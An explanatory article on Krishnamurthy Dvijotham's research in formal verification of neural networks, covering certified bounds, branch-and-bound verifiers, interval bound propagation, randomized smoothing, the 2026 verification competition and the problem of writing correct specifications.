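# Krishnamurthy Dvijotham on formal verification as a route to AI safety, and its limits

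## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and why did Dvijotham accept verifiers that can miss a proof?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that a system does what its designers require. Engineers developed it over several decades for conventional software, and researchers began applying it to neural networks in earnest in the second half of the 2010s. Verifying a neural network means proving that its outputs satisfy a stated condition, called the *specification*, for every input in a stated set. An algorithm that attempts such a proof is a *verifier*. Ordinary evaluation in machine learning is weaker because it only counts the network's mistakes on held-out examples. Verification is attractive for AI safety because a proof could rule out a rare failure that no test set contains, but it is unclear whether anyone can obtain such proofs for networks of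 useful size and for conditions worth proving.

According to *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*, his mentor profile at MATS, a fellowship for AI safety research, Dvijotham co-founded the robust and verified AI team at DeepMind, founded the AI security research team at ServiceNow Research, and is now a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. The sources for his views on verification are co-written papers, a 2019 DeepMind article, the abstract of a talk he gave in 2021, and the research programme he offers MATS fellows, which still includes provable defences against attack. Most of these texts have several authors, so he shares most of the positions below with his co-authors.

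### From a network to an optimisation problem

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and passes every number through a simple nonlinear function. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on networks whose nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A ReLU unit is therefore in one of two states, passing its input through or blocking it, and in either state its graph is a straight line. Verifying these networks is difficult because we don't know which state each unit will be in.

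Much of the early work focused on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets them wrong. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) show a photograph of a three-toed sloth that a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. They also show a copy in which no pixel differs by more than 0.0078, which the classifier labels a race car, again with more than 99% confidence.

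To prove that no such image exists near a given photograph, one first needs an exact statement of what "no such image" means. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, give a general one. In slightly simplified notation, with f for the network, it reads:

for every x in S_in(x_nom), f(x) lies in S_out.

Here x_nom is a nominal input, such as the sloth photograph. S_in is the set of inputs that the guarantee covers, such as every image within some distance ε (the *perturbation radius*) of the photograph. S_out is the set of acceptable outputs, such as those in which "sloth" scores at least as high as "race car". The same formula covers other requirements. For example, a network is monotone if raising an input never lowers the output. To prove this, S_in contains every input at least as large as x_nom in each coordinate, S_out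 contains every output at least as large as f(x_nom), and the proof must hold for every x_nom. S_in can also limit how many pixels an attacker may change. In the paper, linear inequalities must define S_out, and S_in must be a set over which a linear function is easy to maximise.

Next they turn the statement into a search. Take a single inequality, c·y + d ≤ 0, where y is the network's output. Its left-hand side measures the violation: above zero, the output breaks the specification, and below zero it complies with room to spare. So look for the input in S_in that makes the left-hand side as large as possible. If even the largest violation is below zero, no input in the set breaks the specification. (With several inequalities, one repeats the search for each.)

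A verifier can finish the proof without finding the largest violation, though, by computing a number that is provably above it and still below zero. Such a number is a *certified bound*, and most of Dvijotham's early work on verification concerns ways of computing good ones.

A network small enough to check by hand illustrates the problem. Suppose the input x ranges from −1 to 1, the output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the specification is that y is at most 1.5. The violation is y − 1.5. A human reader can see that y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 on this interval, so the largest violation is −0.5 and the specification holds. A verifier has to reach this conclusion from the weights alone, using a method that also works on networks with thousands of units and no such simplification.

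### Why not attack the network and see?

The obvious alternative to proof is to search for an input that violates the specification. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard method: start from an input in S_in, step in the direction that increases the violation fastest, move back to the nearest point in S_in if the step has left it, and repeat. An input with a violation above zero proves the specification false, but the specification may still be false if the search finds none.

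The toy network violates the tighter specification "y is at most 0.9", since y reaches 1 at both ends of the interval. But a search that starts at x = 0 misses the violation. The slopes of the two units cancel there, so the search has no direction to move in and stops with y = 0, far below the limit. A tester who ran only this attack would pass the network. Restarting from a random point would fix this case, but in a network with thousands of input dimensions nobody knows in advance where the search will get stuck or how many restarts are enough.

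Kohli and colleagues report that they and other groups had found many models that looked robust against weak adversaries but had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. They write that testing with a weak adversary gives "a false sense of security". Dvijotham and colleagues had already warned in the 2018 paper that the attack a given algorithm finds may be far from the best one available.

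Strictly, this is a case against weak tests, and stronger tests could answer it. Dvijotham and his co-authors built those too. The 2019 article sets out a three-part programme that includes adversarial testing. Within minutes, the adversaries the team built for reinforcement-learning agents (systems that learn by trial and error) exposed failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed altogether. Agents that matched human performance on average at navigating 3D mazes failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones.

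Another part is specification-consistent training, which pushes the network towards satisfying the specification. The last part is formal verification, which is justified because "no amount of testing can formally guarantee" good behaviour on untested inputs.

Attacks and proofs also work well together. In the 2018 experiments, an attack gave a lower bound on the share of test images whose classification an adversary could change, and the verifier gave an upper bound. The true share, which the researchers could not compute directly, had to lie between the two. If the gap is wide, either the attack is weak or the verifier's bound is loose, and the two numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

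### Three ways to bound the same network

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. Liu and colleagues survey only sound methods, and every verifier that Dvijotham advocates is sound. A *complete verifier* is also guaranteed, given enough time, to return either a proof or a counterexample. An *incomplete verifier* is sound but may fail to prove a true property, in which case it should return "unknown". Liu and colleagues warn that some solvers instead return "violated" because the output region they compute extends beyond S_out, even though the network's real outputs may all lie inside it.

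The incomplete method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for each number in the network, layer by layer. In the toy network, x lies between −1 and 1, and so does −x. Each ReLU output therefore lies between 0 and 1, and their sum between 0 and 2. The bound on the violation is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Because this is above zero, the method fails to prove the specification, even though the specification is true. Reaching y = 2 would require x = 1 in one unit and x = −1 in the other, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that both units have the same x as input.

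A *convex relaxation* keeps that record. It replaces the hard problem with an easier one whose answer is never below the true worst case. Suppose a ReLU unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its graph is flat at zero for negative z and then slopes upward. The relaxation allows any output in the triangle between this graph and the straight line joining its two ends, u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1, the line is (z + 1)/2, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so y is at most 1. The violation is therefore at most −0.5, which completes the proof. Qin and colleagues use this triangle throughout their paper and credit it to earlier work.

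One can also avoid approximation by splitting the problem into cases. If x is zero or more, the units output x and 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, they output 0 and −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. This method gives an exact answer for any ReLU network, because the network is linear once every unit's state is fixed. Two cases are enough here only because both units switch at x = 0. In general, n undecided units can need 2^n cases, which is more than a billion for 30 units.

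### What "settling" bought

That exponential growth is the main reason Dvijotham and his co-authors gave up completeness. Their 2018 paper states that finding the true largest violation is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm avoids a blow-up in running time on the worst cases. Their proof is a few lines long and seems a little loose. It treats verifying a network with one hidden layer as an instance of a problem already proved hard, but a special case of a hard problem can be easy. The conclusion does not depend on this proof, since other researchers had proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is hard.

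A problem that is hard in the worst case may still be manageable in practice, so the state of the tools mattered too. Complete verifiers of the time mainly used either SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has any solution, or mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers, so that a 0 or a 1 can record whether each ReLU is blocking or passing. Qin and colleagues wrote that, in 2019, complete methods could handle at most a few thousand parameters, and only in networks made of straight-line pieces. Incomplete methods, they wrote, could handle several hundred thousand parameters and most of the nonlinear functions in common use. They chose to "settle for *incomplete verification*" in exchange for computational tractability.

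An incomplete verifier fails to certify some networks that meet their specification. This is a real loss but a tolerable one, because the verifier never certifies a network that violates its specification. For someone deciding whether to deploy a system, a missing proof means extra expense or delay, whereas a false proof could have much worse consequences. The papers do not make this argument in these terms, but it follows from their requirement that verifiers be sound.

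Both 2019 texts do spell out a further gain. A bound that is quick to compute and differentiable can go inside the training loop, so that the network is trained to satisfy the specification provably. This makes the looseness of quick bounds less of a problem. Interval bounds are too loose to be useful on an arbitrary network, as the toy example shows, but engineers can train a network on which they are tight.

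### The case for complete verifiers, and the hybrid

The remaining complaint is that an engineer who gets the verdict "unknown" cannot tell whether the specification is true or false. On the toy network, interval arithmetic returns "unknown" for "y is at most 1.5", which is true. The triangle relaxation returns it for "y is at most 0.9", which is false. Its bound on y is 1, so its bound on the violation is 0.1. For the false specification, a complete verifier would return the counterexample x = 1, which the engineer could run, examine, add to the training data, or use to decide that the limit was too strict. The counterexample would also settle whether the fault lies with the network or with the verifier.

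Dvijotham treated complete and incomplete verifiers as compatible. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021), which he co-authored, builds a complete verifier with incomplete ones inside it. Branch and bound starts by computing a certified bound over the whole of S_in. If the bound proves the specification, the verifier stops. If not, it runs the real network on a promising input from the bounding step to check whether that input is a counterexample. If it isn't, the verifier picks one undecided ReLU, splits the problem into a case where the ReLU is "passing" and a case where it is "blocking", and bounds each half separately. Each half's bound is never worse than the bound before the split, and is often better. The verifier drops every piece it can prove safe and keeps splitting the rest, always taking the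 piece with the worst bound next.

The method saves time by stopping early. Suppose the output on the same interval is instead y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), and the specification is that y is at most 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.75, which is too loose to prove the specification. Splitting the first unit at x = 0 lowers the bound to 0 on the left half and 0.5 on the right. Both are below 0.6, so the proof is complete after one split, even though the second unit is still undecided on the right. The method falls back on the 2^n cases when the bounds are bad, so better incomplete verifiers lead directly to faster complete ones. De Palma and colleagues improved both the bounding and the choice of which unit to split, solved hundreds of bounding problems at once on a single graphics processor, and cut average verification times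 by factors of up to 50 compared with earlier complete systems.

Tools of this design now lead the field. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems use it, and in some of those the attacker can change only one pixel. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its makers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, which is close to what Kohli and colleagues hoped for in 2019 when they proposed using AI to help with verification.

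The same competition gives a rough measure of the benefit of completeness. One entrant, SuperSimple, does only what an incomplete approach would do: it attacks the network, then tries bounds without any splitting, then stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs. Since a plain attack finds most of the counterexamples, the ability to return them seems a weaker argument for complete verifiers than textbooks suggest. The advantage of branch and bound shows up in the proofs, though the comparison somewhat overstates it. SuperSimple took part in 17 benchmarks against the winner's 24, and the designers of several image benchmarks had already removed the cases that a simple bounding method could prove.

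A program can also be unsound even when the algorithm it implements is sound. The competition organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, yet they still recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN.

Judging by the 2026 evidence, the 2019 estimate of a few thousand parameters for complete methods is long out of date, but the reason behind it holds up better. One of the competition's benchmarks draws on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust with MTL-IBP, a method from a 2024 paper that Dvijotham co-wrote. The benchmark's designer gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems on these networks, and it ran out of time on 2,994. On the worst of the six networks, it left one problem in seven undecided.

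## How far have certified bounds been scaled towards large models?

Complete and incomplete verifiers both need bounds that are quick to compute and close to the true values if they are to handle larger networks. Between 2018 and 2022, Dvijotham and his co-authors tried several ways of getting both, and each worked but sacrificed something else.

### The dual method

Dvijotham and colleagues start from the search for the largest violation and treat every number inside the network as a separate variable. The layer equations relate these variables. For example, the number z entering a unit must equal a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and the number leaving it must equal ReLU(z). The dual method replaces each equation with a term in the objective, equal to the amount by which the equation fails times a number called a *multiplier*.

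In the toy network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the violation of "y is at most 1.5" is ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 1.5, and the equations are z₁ = x and z₂ = −x. With multipliers μ₁ and μ₂, the new objective is

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 1.5 + μ₁(z₁ − x) + μ₂(z₂ + x),

where x, z₁ and z₂ may each take any value from −1 to 1. On a real run of the network the equations hold and the added terms are zero, so the objective equals the true violation. The maximum also ranges over combinations that no real input produces, so it can only be equal or higher. It is therefore a certified bound, whatever the multipliers are.

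The maximisation is now easy because no term mixes two variables. One picks z₁ to maximise ReLU(z₁) + μ₁z₁, does the same for z₂, and picks x to maximise (μ₂ − μ₁)x. For a ReLU, the best value is always at zero or at one end of the interval, so only three candidates need checking. The paper gives similar formulas for smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

The last step is to choose the multipliers that make the bound as low as possible. Setting both to zero gives 0.5, the same useless bound as interval arithmetic. Setting both to −0.25 gives 0, which is just enough for a proof, and setting both to −0.5 gives the exact bound, −0.5. The bound is a convex function of the multipliers, so small downhill steps lead towards the best one. The method is also *anytime*, meaning an engineer can stop after any step and still have a valid bound.

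A deeper network needs multipliers for both kinds of equation in every hidden layer. It also needs limits on each unit's value in advance, and if these are loose, the final bound is looser too. For ReLU networks, the authors prove that the best multipliers give exactly the linear-programming bound, known as the triangle relaxation. On those networks, the method reaches a known bound with less computation but cannot improve on it.

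In the image tests, each problem (one image and one wrong label) had a time limit of 300 seconds. On smooth networks that classify MNIST handwritten digits, the bounds nearly matched the best attacks for changes of up to 2 of the 255 brightness levels. The authors also obtained what they believed were the first non-trivial bounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They called the quality of their CIFAR-10 model "rather poor", but took the result as a sign that the approach could scale.

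With this time budget, though, checking 10,000 test images against nine wrong labels each could take up to 312 days of computing. A single image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, could take 83 hours.

### Training the network to suit the bound

Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so a bad guess makes the bound looser but never false. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) used a second neural network to guess the multipliers from the classifier's internal values and the correct label. They trained both networks together on a mixture of ordinary classification error and the certified bound.

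On MNIST, this method proved that no attacker could push the error rate above 4.44% with changes of up to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Training took 20 minutes, while an earlier method by Kolter and Wong took five hours on a slightly weaker graphics processor to reach 5.82%. On CIFAR-10, with changes of about 8 brightness levels, the proved limit on the error rate was 73.33%. The method also raised the CIFAR-10 error rate without any attack from 26.27% to 51.36%.

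One of the paper's own comparisons casts some doubt on the learned verifier. When the researchers fixed all the multipliers at zero, which amounts to interval arithmetic, the CIFAR-10 limit was 72.21%, against 70.79% for the best learned version under the same settings. The second network therefore improved the limit by less than 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, though the gain was larger on photographs of house numbers.

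Later that year, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues dropped the second network and trained with interval arithmetic alone in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). They represent the range of each layer's values by a midpoint m and a half-width r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns m into Wm + b and r into |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. They then train the network to classify correctly even when the correct label gets its lowest possible score and every other label gets its highest.

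This training is unstable if done naively, so the researchers had to begin with a perturbation radius of zero and raise it slowly. Successful training shifts the weights until the crude bound is nearly exact. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 68.44% on the error rate, while a far slower verifier based on mixed-integer programming gave 67.96%. The researchers concluded that good verified results did not require tighter relaxations, including their own dual method.

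The speed let them try ImageNet, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Their network had 8 million parameters and 1.8 million hidden units, and they could certify 6.13% of the images against changes of a single brightness level, well above the 0.1% that a constant answer would achieve. However, the network misclassified 84.04% of the images even without an attack, compared with 48.84% for ordinary training. It's hard to imagine anyone deploying a classifier like that, and they said themselves that their results paled beside those of larger networks without guarantees.

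### Networks that nobody trained for verification

Networks cannot always be trained to be verifiable. A company may be unable to change a production model's training pipeline, and sometimes the specification itself contains a learned network. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) therefore returned to tighter bounds in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*.

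They describe a ReLU with input z and output a by three conditions: a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a(a − z) ≤ 0. The first two imply that a(a − z) is at least zero, so the third forces it to be exactly zero, and a must equal either 0 or z. The triangle relaxation bounds each unit separately. A *semidefinite programme*, which optimises over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, can also track products of pairs of values, and therefore how units vary together. However, they estimate that a standard solver would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 internal values.

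Their solution again uses multipliers. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, and improving the multipliers requires the smallest eigenvalue of a very large matrix. The algorithm estimates this eigenvalue by passing vectors forwards and backwards through the network. It never stores the matrix, so memory grows only in proportion to the number of units. The final certificate uses an exact eigenvalue calculation instead of the estimate, and this takes about five minutes on a large network.

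Dathathri and colleagues' verifier proved 87.8% of images safe for a digit classifier trained only to resist attacks, up from 0.4% with linear programming. Their attack failed on 95.2%, leaving only 7.4% neither proved safe nor successfully attacked. On a CIFAR-10 network of about 200,000 parameters, the proved share rose from 5.8% to 39.6%, while 53.0% survived attack. On a larger network, with about 2 million parameters, 64.0% of images survived attack, but the verifier could prove only 32.8% safe. Some of the problems took three hours each on a graphics processor. Dathathri and colleagues report that the gap widened in preliminary experiments on bigger networks, and that scaling up would need new ideas in the formulation or the solver. Because memory was no longer the obstacle, these results are the clearest evidence in Dvijotham's own work that guarantees shrink as models grow.

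Consistent with this, he wrote in the abstract of a 2021 Los Alamos National Laboratory talk, *Neural Network Verification*, that finding algorithms that are both tight and scalable "has remained a challenge". He described his team's algorithms as important steps towards that goal. By "tight" he meant able to prove properties whenever they are true.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

*Randomized smoothing* avoids the problem by using only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the label with the most votes. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote shares cannot change much, whatever the classifier is.

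Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made this exact in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no change of Euclidean length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the bound is 1.16.

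Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it from a sample. The resulting certificate can be wrong, with a small probability chosen beforehand, so the method is not sound in the strict sense. The certificate also covers only the voting system, not the original classifier used alone.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Carlini, Tramèr, Dvijotham and colleagues (2022) put a denoiser in front of the classifier in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* They used an off-the-shelf 552-million-parameter diffusion model, built to generate images by removing noise, and an off-the-shelf 305-million-parameter classifier, without retraining either. At the smallest radius they tested on ImageNet, they beat the previous best result by 14 percentage points.

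The table gives their ImageNet results. The second column converts each radius into the change per pixel value, assuming the attacker spreads the change evenly across a 224 by 224 colour image.

| Euclidean radius | Even change per pixel value (levels out of 255) | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 38.1% | 77.1% |
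| 2.0 | 1.31 | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| 3.0 | 1.97 | 13.1% | 60.0% |

The 71.1% figure thus covers a change of only a third of a brightness level when the change is spread evenly over the image, although it also covers larger changes concentrated in a few pixels. The changes that turned the sloth into a race car were up to two levels. For an image of this size, a radius of about 3 is needed to cover every such change, and certified accuracy at that radius is 13.1%.

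Sampling limits the radius too. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above about 0.9993, which caps the radius at 3.2σ. A larger radius therefore needs more noise or vastly more samples, and under heavy noise the denoiser starts to add details that belong to other objects. Sampling is also slow, taking about four hours for 10,000 copies at the 1.5 seconds per image that Carlini and colleagues report.

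The trade-off remained three years later. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) proposes a more flexible denoiser but concedes that "to this day, RS [randomized smoothing] can only certify against small attacks" and that doing so lowers accuracy on legitimate inputs.

### The size frontier in 2026

The 2026 verification competition shows how far methods that do look inside the network have scaled. Its largest networks make this progress look greater than it is. The two largest after the 138-million-parameter classifier are an image generator with 68 million parameters, for which the verifier varies only five inputs, and an artificial network with two inputs and 67 million parameters, mostly zeros. The more typical image classifiers in the competition's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

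Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved more for small perturbations than for larger ones. Ladner and colleagues give certified accuracies for the six MTL-IBP classifiers, whose training combines interval bound propagation with training on attacks. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the best of these has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, up from 50.02% for Gowal and colleagues in 2018. At 8/255 the figure is 35.49%, up from 32.04%, a gain of three and a half points in eight years. The 8/255 network's accuracy without attack is only 57.19%, while an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier exceeds 95%.

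Making the networks wider did not reliably help. At 2/255, a wider version was more accurate on untouched images (85.37% against 83.54%), but its certified accuracy fell to 60.28%. The verifier left one problem in seven undecided on this network, more than twice as many as on the narrower one. The extra timeouts are enough to account for the whole drop, so the wider network may be just as robust but harder to verify. On TinyImageNet, the wider network did slightly better despite more timeouts.

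Language models are further away. They use the transformer architecture, and the two networks in the competition's image transformer benchmark have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The benchmark's designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. The language benchmark, safeNLP, has sentence classifiers of about 4,000 parameters, for tasks such as detecting whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the classifier that takes those numbers as input.

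Dvijotham co-authored a 2019 paper with Huang, Stanforth and colleagues that used interval bound propagation to certify robustness to symbol substitutions in text. Work on bigger models has also begun. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen subtitled "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". But none of the competition's benchmarks contains a language model that generates text.

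Some verification teams are also giving up certainty so they can handle larger networks. Two of the thirteen competing tools, NNV and n2v, now offer a statistical mode, which the NNV team write scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Carlini and colleagues made the same trade-off in 2022 with a combined system of 857 million parameters, far larger than anything in the 2026 competition.

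### Would Lipschitz layers help?

In his 2026 research programme for MATS, Dvijotham proposes to combine and scale two kinds of provable defence, randomized smoothing and *Lipschitz-constrained training*. A function is Lipschitz with constant K if changing its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than K·d. If the correct label's score leads every other score by at least m, and each lead is Lipschitz with constant K, then no input change shorter than m/K can alter the classification. Computing this certificate takes one ordinary run of the network, with no sampling or search.

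The hard part is getting a small K. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K for the whole network, but often a needlessly large one. In the toy network, each of the two weight layers has a constant of √2, so the product is 2, although the true constant is 1. Since y = 0 at x = 0, the product only shows that y is at most 2, which is no better than the bound from interval arithmetic. With 50 layers of constant 2, the product exceeds a quadrillion. Lipschitz-constrained training therefore constrains every layer to a constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1 at any depth.

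Smoothing also limits how steeply the vote shares can change, because it averages over noise. This limit depends on σ and not on the network. Dvijotham's programme does not specify how to combine smoothing with limits on the network's own slope. One natural possibility is that a network with a limited slope would classify noisy copies more consistently, which would raise p and therefore the radius.

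In principle, this proposal is a good answer to one form of the objection that guarantees shrink as models grow. The semidefinite bounds loosened on larger networks, whereas the smoothing formula doesn't include network size, and if every layer has a Lipschitz constant of one, the product of those constants doesn't grow with depth. But the proposal is a plan without results, and it doesn't answer other forms of the objection. Smoothing multiplies the computation for every query by the number of noisy copies, which matters more as each run needs more computation. Lipschitz layers avoid this but require training the model under the constraint from the start, and a network with a limited slope may be unable to separate similar inputs by a wide enough margin. Neither method offers an obvious way to make the certified radius large without losing accuracy.

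Text raises a further difficulty because Euclidean distance isn't defined between sentences. It can be measured between the lists of numbers that represent them, as in safeNLP. Its designers generate rewordings of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all their representations, and ask for a proof over that box. The proof depends on which rewordings they included and on whether every point in the box represents a sentence with the same meaning.

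## Who decides what is to be proved, and can it be written down?

The safeNLP proofs hold over a box that the benchmark's designers drew, and every proof depends on some choice like this. A verifier checks a system against the specification that someone wrote down, which may not be what that person wanted. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Someone wants a program that sorts a list, and writes the specification "the output is in increasing order". A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, but a verifier cannot detect that omission.

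Their benchmark includes 182 cases in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, where the formal specification doesn't match the English description. All 182 pass verification, which confirms that the verifier gives no warning of the mismatch. Cases had to pass to be included, so the number doesn't show how common such errors are.

Kohli and colleagues define a bug as behaviour inconsistent with the specification, meaning "the intended functionality" of the system. This definition works only if the written condition matches the intention. Dvijotham and his co-authors have tried to bring the two closer by letting engineers state richer conditions and by choosing a task for which mathematics defines the right answer.

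### Richer conditions on the output

The 2018 dual method needs a specification written as linear inequalities on the network's output. These can express "sloth scores at least as high as race car", but often the consequences of a mistake matter more than whether one occurs. Qin and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's vision system can be allowed to mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. They wrote down three specifications that linear inequalities cannot express.

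One concerns a network that predicts how a swinging pendulum moves. The pendulum's state consists of its horizontal position w, its height h and its angular velocity ω. With mass m, length l and gravitational acceleration g, its energy is

E(w, h, ω) = mgh + ½ml²ω².

Friction drains energy from a real pendulum, so the predicted next state (w′, h′, ω′) must never have more energy than the current one:

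E(w′, h′, ω′) ≤ E(w, h, ω).

Another limits how far a classifier's mistakes stray in meaning. Let i be the true label of image x, d(i, j) the distance in meaning between labels i and j, and P(j|x) the probability that the classifier gives to label j. The specification is

Σⱼ d(i, j)·P(j|x) ≤ t,

where t is a limit that the engineer chooses. Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, "dog" is at distance 0.2 and "truck" at distance 1, and that t is 0.23. A classifier that gives 60% to "dog" and 40% to "cat" has the wrong label but passes, with 0.12. One that gives 70% to "cat" and 30% to "truck" has the right label but fails, with 0.30.

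The last applies to a system that reads N handwritten digits and adds them up. If iₙ is the true digit and jₙ the digit the system reads, the expected error in the total must stay small:

E|Σₙ(jₙ − iₙ)| ≤ t.

Reading a 3 as an 8 and an 8 as a 3 does no harm here, because the errors cancel.

To verify such conditions, Qin and colleagues require them to be *convex-relaxable*. Suppose F(x, y) is the violation for input x and output y, and z is its value. A condition is convex-relaxable if an efficient procedure can construct a bounded convex set that contains every triple (x, y, z) with z = F(x, y), for all inputs in S_in and all outputs within known limits. The verifier searches this set for the largest z, using the triangle relaxation for the ReLU units. The set includes some impossible triples, but it contains every real one, so the largest z is a certified upper bound on the violation.

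The classifier's probabilities come from the softmax formula, P(j|x) = exp(yⱼ)/Σₖ exp(yₖ). Multiplying both sides of the specification by the denominator gives Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)·(d(i, j) − t) ≤ 0. The relaxation then lets each exponential take any value between its curve and the straight line joining the curve's ends. For example, if yⱼ ranges from 0 to 1, the true exponential at 0.5 is 1.65, but the relaxation allows values up to 1.86. Qin and colleagues handle the squares in the energy condition with a semidefinite relaxation.

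### What the experiments found

The bounds were tight for small perturbations. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with t = 0.23, the share of images proved safe was within 0.9 percentage points of the share on which an attack failed, at every radius up to 6/255. For sums of two digits with t = 1, the gap was below 1.5 points up to a radius of 2/255, but about 13 points at 6/255. Qin and colleagues suspect that the products of probabilities in the formula loosened the bound.

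The pendulum has only three state variables, so they could compare the relaxation with a brute-force search over 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02 the search found no violation for 73.98% of test states, and the relaxation proved 70.00% safe. At 0.06 the gap had grown to 22.05 points. (A grid search is strictly a very dense test, since it doesn't check the points in between.)

They also asked whether verification reveals anything that ordinary testing misses. For each specification they trained two models, A and B, with similar accuracy on test data. For the pendulum, B learned only to predict the next state, while A's training also penalised violations of the energy condition. The verifier proved the condition at a radius of 0.06 for 64.16% of test states with A and 34.53% with B. When they ran each model forward for 200 steps, A's pendulum came to rest hanging straight down, as a real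 one would, while B's kept swinging. The figures for the semantic specification were 93.5% for A and 84.3% for B. A's labels were also more consistent in meaning across a two-dimensional slice between pictures of an aeroplane, a ship and a truck.

This is fair evidence that a well-chosen specification can distinguish between models that a test set cannot. It is weaker evidence for the value of formal proof, because running model B for 200 steps exposes the fault without a verifier. Much of the benefit may have come from writing down the energy condition and training on it.

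The energy condition has the same weakness as the sorting example. A network that ignores its input and always predicts a pendulum hanging at rest would satisfy the condition for every real state, since no state has less energy. Qin and colleagues avoided this by also training their models to predict accurately, but the proof alone wouldn't rule out such a network.

### A task with an exact specification

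In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) call conditions such as robustness *partial specifications*, because a network can satisfy them and still give wrong answers. They looked for a task whose specification could be complete, and chose compressed sensing.

Suppose a signal is a list of 50 numbers, exactly five of them non-zero, and a device reports only 30 weighted sums of those numbers. Infinitely many signals fit the sums, but knowing that only five entries are non-zero can narrow them down to one. The network receives the sums and gives a score zᵢ for each position i. The specification requires that, for every allowed signal, zᵢ is positive where the signal is non-zero and negative everywhere else. Once the positions are known, solving linear equations recovers the values.

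There are about 2.1 million ways to place five non-zero entries among 50. The verifier uses branch and bound, but splits on where the non-zero entries lie instead of on the states of ReLU units. Bunel and colleagues trained networks for signals of 30, 40 and 50 numbers and proved them all correct, taking from seconds to hours. They also proved a network correct for a harder version in which some measurements report only whether a sum exceeds a threshold. That network handled signals of 15 numbers, using five ordinary measurements and four threshold ones.

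In one setting, with 30 numbers and 15 measurements, they found a signal on which basis pursuit, a standard algorithm for this problem, gives the wrong answer. Their network provably gets every such signal right. The comparison somewhat favours the network because, unlike basis pursuit, it can exploit the fact that non-zero entries are at least 0.5.

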